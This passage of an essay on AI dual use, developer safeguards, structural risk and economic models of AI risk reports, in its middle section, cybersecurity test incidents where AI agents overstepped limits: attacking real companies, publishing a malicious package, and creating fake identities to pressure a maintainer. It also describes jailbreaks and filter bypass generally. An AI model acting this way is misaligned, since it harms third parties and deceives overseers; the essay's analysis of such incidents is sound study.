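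Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models' answers about which DNA and materials to order were often wrong, and people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result is reassuring, but less so than it first seems. With only nine completions in total, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

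AI seems to help beginners much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also describes a two-armed robot, directed by AI models, that can grow cell cultures about as well as a person. If the main obstacle in Hong's trial was poor manual skill, such robots could remove some of it. We also don't know how much language models help beginners use specialised design tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well models operate those tools, but leaves measuring their help to beginners for future work.

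### What can the developer observe?

Developers have several ways to sort good uses from bad ones. The cheapest is to forbid bad uses in the terms that customers accept. These terms give the company grounds to close an account or go to court, which matters to a business with a reputation to lose. But the company can't tell from them how customers use the product, and someone planning a poisoning can accept them like any other customer.

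Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model can base a refusal on the whole conversation, including any reasons the user gives, but the user may be lying. The user may also split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless, or find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets around the training. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The size of the search shows that the company took the problem seriously and suggests that it is hard to solve.

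Automatic filters add a second barrier. These separate programs score requests or answers for danger and block those above some threshold, so someone who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the filter. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran with OpenAI's biological filters disabled. The model achieved the highest score so far on three of four knowledge tests. Like Hong's trial, these tests show what a model can do, and an ordinary customer might get much less out of it. Filters also work from text, so they cannot tell the engineer from the thief if both type the same words.

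A developer needs information from outside the conversation to separate good uses from evil ones. With verified access, users prove who they are and where they work before they can use the most sensitive abilities. "Equipping defenders" in this way is the first part of OpenAI's plan for biodefence. A verified employer makes an innocent purpose much more likely but does not prove it, since a qualified scientist can have a grudge and someone can steal a login. Verification also favours people with well-known employers. A self-taught programmer who finds security flaws for small charities may have no proof of her work.

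A developer can also stage the release, giving a new model to a few users before everyone else. OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Staging the release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, and it lets the developer watch real use on a small scale. However, the developer chooses testers it trusts not to misuse the model, so it learns little from them about what malicious users will do.

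Account bans come last, after the developer has seen a pattern of requests over days or weeks. Forty questions about forty hospitals' networks look like preparation for an attack, even if any one of them could be innocent. But a ban cannot undo the help already given, and the user may come back under another name. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes his agency's finding that some attackers get access to AI models through illegal resellers. A reseller can mix one attacker's requests with those of many other customers, which makes the pattern harder to see.

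None of these methods lets a developer observe what a user intends. Developers can still infer intentions from what people do, as courts do, but a court hears evidence for days, usually after the harm, whereas a chatbot has to answer within seconds. Intentions can also change. A student may ask about a poison out of curiosity and remember the answer a year later, when he is angry with somebody.

### Why most blocked requests are innocent

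Most of the requests that even an excellent filter blocks will be innocent, because almost nobody who asks about viruses or passwords is planning a crime. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests are malicious.

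The filter correctly allows 999 of every 1,000 innocent requests, but it still does badly because there are about 100,000 innocent requests for every malicious one. It catches almost all the malicious requests, but wrongly blocks about 100 innocent requests for every malicious one it catches.

The developer can change the threshold at which the filter blocks a request. The middle row of the table uses the figures above, and the other rows use invented figures to show how the trade-off might work.

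| Filter setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Innocent requests flagged | Malicious share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 0 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 | 7% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 19 more malicious requests and blocks about 9,000 more innocent ones. Moving to the strict setting catches just one more malicious request and blocks another 90,000 innocent ones. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, that last step wastes 15,000 hours. That would be absurd to stop one fraudulent email, but well worth it to prevent a pandemic. A developer can therefore reasonably choose a strict filter for dangerous virology and a lenient one for questions about passwords. It should also consider how likely the malicious user is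 to succeed, and Hong's trial suggests that most beginners in biology would fail.

Staff could review the flagged requests before blocking anyone. At five minutes each, 10,100 reviews would take about 840 hours, and the reviewers would still have to guess at people's motives. A second automatic check could help more if it used different information from the first filter, such as whether the account belongs to a verified laboratory. If this check confirmed 99% of the malicious requests that the first filter flagged and cleared 99% of the innocent ones, about 98 malicious and 100 innocent requests would be blocked, so roughly half of the blocks would be correct.

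A determined attacker can also try more than once. If each malicious request has a 1% chance of getting through, and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But an account with dozens of flagged requests is easy to notice, so a developer that combines filters with bans can stop many people whom a filter alone would let through. The developer still can't count its failures accurately, because abuse that gets past every check looks like ordinary use.

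### When anyone can download the model

Most of these methods stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it then has no requests to filter and no accounts to ban. It can still forbid evil uses in the licence, but it will rarely know when someone breaks the terms. The model keeps its trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove by training it further. Companies that host an open-weight model may add their own filters, but a malicious user can avoid those companies.

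The developer's main chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending its patients' records to another company, and a laboratory in Nairobi can adapt one to local crops without first convincing a company in California that it is trustworthy. Researchers can also look inside the model and repeat one another's experiments. With a closed model, they can study only what the company lets them see, and the company may change the model halfway through their work.

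Open weights also spread power. Under verified access, a few companies decide which biologists and security researchers get the best tools. They may decide well, but a researcher they wrongly refuse has few alternatives if nobody publishes a comparable model. Knowledge can become uneven too, as it has with the cryptography discoveries. Two companies and some officials know which widely used algorithms are weak, but most people who rely on those algorithms do not.

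The risk is already real, at least in cybersecurity. Whitehouse quotes the agency's finding that attackers can now work quickly, persistently and cheaply, using both "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Closing every new model would make their work harder, but they would keep the models they already have, and some would still buy access to closed ones.

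Defenders of open release often say that we should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already obtain. The AI company Reflection tried to estimate this for its Beam model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan dangerous biological work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But the trial had few participants, one very unusual result and no laboratory work, so it is weak evidence that the risk is low.

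Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a single release. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk becomes large. And for the first model published with a new dangerous ability, the marginal risk includes all the risk from that ability.

Keeping a model's weights private may not delay public access to similar abilities for long. Epoch AI, a research group cited in *BioTIER* (2026), estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. That may be long enough for a bank to repair its software, but not for a country to replace its cryptography. The case for open weights seems strong for most models, because similar abilities are already available. It is much weaker for a model that would give thousands of strangers a catastrophic ability for the first time, because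 a few months' delay does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can reverse.

### Is the technology neutral?

The use claim usually depends on the idea that technology is neutral. The opposing view is that a technology can be good or bad in itself. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, the technology investor Reid Hoffman (2024) rejected both. He agreed that people use dynamite to dig tunnels as well as to fight wars. But he thought cigarettes and the atomic bomb show how much the neutral view leaves out, and asked his audience to imagine that Nazi Germany had built the bomb first. He called technology "value-sculpted", meaning that it starts with properties of its own and people then shape it.

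Dual use gives some support to the view that AI is neutral. A mathematical shortcut is not evil in itself, and an engineer needs the same skill to repair login software as a thief needs to exploit it. People who say AI is inherently bad have trouble explaining why defenders are better off for having found the cryptographic weaknesses first.

Still, releasing an ability is not necessarily neutral. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods in full on 5 December, they could have done far more harm than by publishing them after everyone has changed to the new algorithms, even though the knowledge and the readers' intentions would be the same. The companies would be responsible for some of the extra harm, even though somebody else would carry out the attacks. An ability with two uses may also help one more than the other. It may favour attackers if repairs are slow, or doctors if making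 a weapon takes rare skill.

A more modest version of the opposing view is that developers build values into a product through the choices they make, and this fits the evidence well. A developer that picks the strict filter has decided that catching one more malicious request is worth 90,000 interruptions. A developer that accepts only university credentials has decided whose curiosity to trust. Both developers make these judgements about good and evil uses before any particular user types anything.

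Hoffman would shape AI by releasing it early and widely, much as OpenAI proposed in 2023. But early release is a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the first problem may be very big.

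## Do the dangers come only from evil uses?

Terms of use, filters and account bans are ways to stop people who want to do harm. If those people were the main source of danger, a society that could stop them could develop AI as fast as it liked. The political scientist Ian Bremmer discussed a related idea on a panel during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026) introduces his remarks by suggesting that the biggest risks may come from people's choices about AI rather than from the technology itself.

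The view that AI's dangers come only from evil uses has considerable merit. A voice-cloning program is no threat to a pensioner's savings until a fraudster uses it to deceive her. Courts and police forces also have centuries of experience of dealing with people who harm others, and blaming the machine can let those people off too easily.

But "how people use AI" has a narrow reading, in which the danger comes from people with bad intentions, and a broad one, in which it can come from any human decision about AI, including those of well-meaning developers. Bremmer probably accepts the broad one. GZERO Media's *Agentic AI* reports that he told a 2025 summit in Abu Dhabi that whoever wins in AI will "determine in large part what society looks like". That could be a problem even if the winners were kind. The contrast between good and evil uses suggests the narrow reading, which leaves out the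 harm that well-meant decisions can cause.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that most analysts sorted the risks into misuse and accidents. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Misalignment can cause accidents, but so can simpler failures, such as a self-driving car failing to recognise a cyclist. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that sorting risks into misuse and accidents missed a third source, which they called structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push people toward dangerous decisions.

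Their historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. The timetables were so tightly connected that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, although the trains ran as designed and many governments thought they were defending themselves. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if the account is even partly right, a technology can contribute to a disaster without breaking down or being misused.

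We can tell the three apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a fraudster had stayed honest, his victims would have kept their money, so the harm is misuse. A crash is an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it. A harm is structural if replacing any one person would have made little difference, because the next person would have faced the same pressures.

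Real cases often mix these causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have left the brake on, but they would have faced the same pressure to turn it off.

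### Tests that reached real computers

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The company later found a fourth.

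All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The tester invents a scenario, hides secret information (the "flag") on a computer in a simulated network, and asks the model to break in and find it. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a configuration mistake that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had noticed.

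Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the invented target's name, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had received false information about their environment. It revised that judgement in September, mostly because of Mythos 5. Its researchers had restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence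 was unambiguous.

Anthropic identified two faults. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could hurt somebody. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. They were trying to do what the testers had asked, using methods the testers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

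The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

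In the worst case, an agent with no instructions to deceive anyone submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Better information would probably not have been enough to prevent this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the test in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

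None of these incidents involved an evil use or a malicious customer who could have been banned. The testers wanted to know how much the models could help criminals so that developers could add safeguards before release, which is a good use of AI by almost any definition.

Someone who thinks people are the real risk could reply that people still caused the incidents. Somebody left a connection open, somebody else switched off the filters, and the exercise itself was an attack. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the tests would have prevented its incidents, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The reply is correct, but it supports only the broad reading, because the people involved were careless at worst. Catching every fraudster and terrorist would not have prevented any of these attacks.

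So far, misalignment of this kind has done limited damage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's own report. If they are right, the danger will grow as models become more capable, unless safeguards and alignment training improve too.

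### Two companies that cut their tests

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now thinks that leaving out one set of training tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. The tasks were designed to teach appropriate limits, and included impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and the company expected customers to agree.

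Anthropic doubted the quality of the exercises, and its tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, so this was not simply a choice of sales over safety. But a company that has to win customers will always be tempted to settle such doubts in favour of the product customers prefer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this temptation can lead to harm that nobody wants. Companies A and B have each finished a new model and must decide whether to test it for six months or two. If they release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If one releases earlier, it takes $3 billion of the other's business, so it earns $8 billion and the slower company earns $2 billion.

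Each model tested for only two months has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An accident by either model would cost each company $10 billion, because frightened customers would leave the whole industry. Each rushed model therefore reduces each company's expected profit by $1 billion. The table shows the remaining expected profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests for six months | B tests for two months |
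|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 1, B: 7 |
| A tests for two months | A: 7, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B tests for six months, A earns $7 billion by hurrying and $5 billion by testing too. If B hurries, A earns $3 billion by hurrying and $1 billion by testing. A earns $2 billion more by hurrying in either case, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had tested.

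The public does worse. If an accident costs everybody else $50 billion, two hurried models have an expected public cost of $10 billion, which is not in the table. All of these figures would be the same if every customer were a hospital or a school, so a law against evil uses would not change them.

One careful company can't solve the problem alone either. If A tests for six months anyway, it gives up $2 billion and halves the expected public cost. But in a market with ten such companies, one company's restraint would remove only a tenth of the danger. A penalty of more than $2 billion for any company that cuts its tests would change the outcome, because hurrying would no longer be profitable.

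The example is too pessimistic about real companies. They compete year after year, so a reputation for careful testing can be worth money, and some executives care about more than profit. The result also depends on the numbers, since a company would test for six months even without a penalty if its own expected loss from hurrying were more than the $3 billion it could take from its competitor.

Still, the pressure seems real. A safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most", quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. One resignation letter is weak evidence, but the employees' open letter in July and Altman's reason for dropping OpenAI's profit cap support the same conclusion.

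Governments that race each other have the same problem, and no court or regulator above them can impose the penalty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, an American defence official, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A general on the other side could say the same, and both countries might end up with weapons that neither trusted.

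### Welcome products and concentrated power

The two companies took a risk that they could have recognised as wrong, but structural harm can also come from uses that are lawful, safe and popular. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention several ways this could happen. AI may give big companies an advantage, because a larger business can serve each customer more cheaply. It may lead employers to prefer machines to workers. It may also make personal data easier to collect and sell.

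Imagine a region where 2,000 bookkeepers each earn $50,000 a year from small shops, $100 million in all. An AI company offers to do the same work for $20 million a year, and all the shops switch. Each shop saves money, for a total of $80 million a year, and the accounts may contain fewer mistakes. But 2,000 households lose the income that supported them, and $20 million a year now goes to one company.

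If the bookkeepers find other work that pays as well, the region is richer and the change is a clear success. If they can't, the shops' savings have come partly at the bookkeepers' expense. Either way, the company has gained power as well as money, though no shopkeeper chose any of this when she signed up for cheaper bookkeeping. Once the bookkeepers have moved on, the company could triple its price to $60 million, and the shops would still be paying less than they used to. It would also know which shops were about to fail before their own banks did.

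Competition could prevent the worst of it. Another AI company might offer the service for less, or the shops might run an open-weight model themselves. Anthropic's recent price cuts suggest that customers still have alternatives, but its revenue growth shows how quickly money can flow to one supplier. To tell whether society has become less equal, we would also need to know who lost income and who saved money.

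People can like a product and still worry about what it does to society. RSIS cites a Gallup study in which nearly half of the youngest American employees thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, yet most young adults in the country use chatbots regularly, according to other research. Those who do both may be wrong about the risks, but they are not inconsistent, because one person who stops using a chatbot gives up its help and has almost no effect on the job market.

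Energy use follows the same pattern, since one student's question to a chatbot uses very little electricity but billions of questions use a great deal. In a speech at AI for Good, the summit it founded to promote good uses of AI, ITU acknowledged that electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030 and that AI was disrupting workforces. Good uses could cause both of these harms.

### Can "for good" include careful development and fair shares?

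Supporters of the phrase "AI for good" can reply that it has always applied to developers and societies as well as users. A developer who skips safety tests is not acting for good, and neither is a society that lets a few people keep all the benefits. GZERO Media (2026) reports from the July summit that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, wants guardrails to make AI development safe, responsible and equitable.

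Pope Leo XIV (2026) likewise asked AI's designers, the people it affects, and both rich and poor countries to build a future "not for a privileged few, but for the entire human family". In his encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, he wrote that AI is not "inherently evil" but also "not neutral", according to Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026). His argument therefore does not depend only on users' intentions.

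This wider reading is fair. The governments at Bletchley had already applied the phrase to design and development, and the declaration that followed India's summit in February 2026, endorsed by 90 countries, covered access to AI models and retraining for workers. The wider reading also covers every harm described above, but it is hard to act on.

A fraudster told to use AI for good knows what he has to stop doing, but an AISI tester doesn't, because she already believes that she is developing AI carefully. Internet access makes her test more realistic, so it may reveal a danger that an isolated test would miss. After the incident, AISI decided that staff must actively justify internet access and that monitoring must be able to block out-of-scope actions during a test. She can follow those instructions, but she could not have worked them out from the principle of using AI for good.

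Company A has a harder problem. It could test for six months and lose customers to B, or hurry and hope to spend some of the extra profit on safety. Sincere people could argue that either choice does more good, much as they disagree about whether Anthropic should stay at the frontier. The shopkeeper has nothing to avoid. If she keeps her bookkeeper out of loyalty, she may lose her shop to a competitor who let theirs go, with little effect on the AI company.

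The wider reading still has some value because it gives developers and governments some of the responsibility that the narrow one puts entirely on users. A minister who accepts it has a reason to consider testing requirements, competition law or help for the bookkeepers, but she still has to choose among them and decide how much each should cost. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that many "AI for good" efforts focused on single companies or countries, when many of the risks required people to change their behaviour together. They wrote that countries would therefore have to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on limits, and be able to detect and punish anyone who broke them.

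## How could benefits and risks be weighed against each other?

Saying that the benefits of AI must be balanced against its risks implies that someone could calculate the balance. The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For AI, this requires a probability of disaster and a way to measure deaths and income in the same units. Leaders who talk about balance rarely offer either, but economists have tried to provide them.

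### When it pays to wait

Suppose a government must decide whether to let an AI system run the country's electricity grid. There is a 90% chance that the system is sound and will save $100 billion, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that will cause $600 billion of damage. The expected value of switching it on today is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = $30 billion, so the government should apparently go ahead.

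But suppose a year of testing would reveal any fault. Waiting would cost $10 billion in lost savings, but the government would then switch the system on only if it were fault-free, so the expected value would be 0.9 × $90 billion = $81 billion. Waiting is much better than going ahead today, even though going ahead today is better than never going ahead.

This result depends on the assumptions that nobody can undo the damage and that the tests will be informative. The table shows the outcomes, in billions of dollars, if either assumption is false.

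| | Switch on today | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The damage is irreversible and the tests reveal any fault | 30 | 81 |
| Engineers can limit the damage to $20 billion, and the tests reveal any fault | 88 | 81 |
| The damage is irreversible and the tests reveal nothing | 30 | 21 |

People who want to speed up AI development should explain how they would reverse a mistake, and people who want to delay it should explain what they expect to learn in the meantime. Amodei did not support a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little from the models of the time.

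Businesses face a milder version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which expecting AI to improve faster makes it more valuable to a firm but may make installing today's version everywhere less attractive. A hospital that expects much better software next year might run a small trial now and sign the large contract later. It would have less reason to wait if today's software already saved it a lot of money, or if its staff could learn only by using the software for real work.

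### Growth against extinction

The best-known attempt to do the sum for AI as a whole is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year it runs, but also brings a probability d each year that everyone dies. Society should keep running the AI as long as

g > d × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6.

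Suppose another year of AI raises consumption by 10% (g) but carries a 1% risk of death (d), and people value life at 6 times a year's consumption (v). The gain is worth 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should continue. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches g/d, which is 10.

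How long that takes depends on how much extra money improves the life of someone who is already rich. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which is when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at this level of risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

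Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, and v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk.

| Risk aversion | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
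|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. With a risk aversion of 2, and death counted as 0, an average American life today scores 6 and no life can score more than 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so there is little reason to risk death for it. With logarithmic utility, where risk aversion is 1, well-being has no ceiling, so enough growth can justify almost any risk.

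Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people invest or buy insurance, but those choices don't show how to compare a much richer humanity with no humanity at all. Choosing a level of risk aversion for that comparison requires judging how good a life with 55 times as much to spend would be, which is partly a moral judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to run it for four years or forty.

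The answer also depends on the level of risk. If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is 5, which is less than 6, so society should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The difference between them is well within the range of expert disagreement, yet with logarithmic utility it changes how long society should run AI from forty years to zero.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, Jones supposed that society takes the whole risk at once in exchange for raising growth from 2% to 10% a year. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. That limit would rise only to 7.1% if AI made everyone infinitely rich immediately, but to 29% if AI brought the faster growth and also halved death rates, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100. Extra years of life don't lose their value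 the way extra money does, so medical progress is a much better argument than economic growth for taking risks with AI.

The first model assumes that the risk per year is fixed and that society can stop when it chooses. Jones acknowledges that safety research might reduce the risk, in which case it could be better to delay. The second assumption may be the bigger problem. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an online commentary, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". A recommendation to stop after four and a half years is of little use if competing companies or countries carry on.

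In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that because everyone alive today will die of something, even a high chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting if AI could greatly extend their lives. He often favors moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

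Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply was that the paper's view is worth working out even if it isn't the whole of ethics, since it may be one part of a more plausible view.

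That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but not to use its answer as policy. The calculation leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which a parent may have as well as the wish to live longer. Giving more weight to future people doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's second model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise that risk above 90% if AI also halves death rates, because future generations would live longer too.

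### Learning before everyone depends on it

In Jones's model, society either runs the AI or stops it. In practice, a country could let translators use it this year and power stations in ten years' time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled this gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

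In the model, society learns about the risk simply because time passes. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. It is therefore best for the industries that would suffer the least damage to adopt first, and for the others to follow as confidence grows. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years.

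If the technology adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit.

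In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too early because they pay for only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if the result is a disaster for democracy. In the model, a government could correct this with a different tax for each industry, if it knew enough about the damage. A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low, and let the rest choose freely.

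The argument for such slow adoption fails if people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify early experiments in a few industries, and that faster adoption might be best if regulators could prevent misuse. Their model also works only if the technology's growth rate is below the rate at which people discount the future, which they set at 4%, so it can't handle the 10% growth in Jones's model. I would not treat "40 years" as a timetable, but the reason for going slowly where adoption can't be reversed is sound.

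### Could faster growth be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological development can reduce risk, because standing still is dangerous too. If existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, a world that stopped inventing things would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. To survive much longer, it would need inventions that lower that risk.

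Now suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with the same 0.1% annual risk, before it reaches a safe one. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If faster progress cuts it to 50 years, the risk is about 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, much as rich countries tend to spend more on clean air. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and growth makes the safer period come sooner.

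The benefit can be modest. In one example, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 65%. That would still be an enormous gain if humanity's whole future depended on it.

The argument for faster progress is stronger when risk comes from having a technology than when it comes from inventing one. Invention can be like Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't make any pull safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on this kind of risk. AI carries both kinds. Criminals can misuse an open-weight model for as long as it is available, and the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

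The paper also assumes that governments respond well to danger and that protective technologies speed up along with everything else. It shows that if safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, a future that humanity had a chance of surviving can become one in which catastrophe is certain. A commenter on an earlier version, in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI, because the fear of falling behind China already shapes American policy.

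In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that some rate of technological growth, usually above zero, minimises total risk. A world growing more slowly than this could become both richer and safer by speeding up, and would face a trade-off only if its growth exceeded that rate. They do not settle in the abstract whether AI development is above or below that rate.

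### What is safety worth, and what would it cost?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and estimates how much a country should spend on making it safer. The estimate starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 while trying to limit a pandemic that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened.

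In the main case, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Jones finds that the country should then spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

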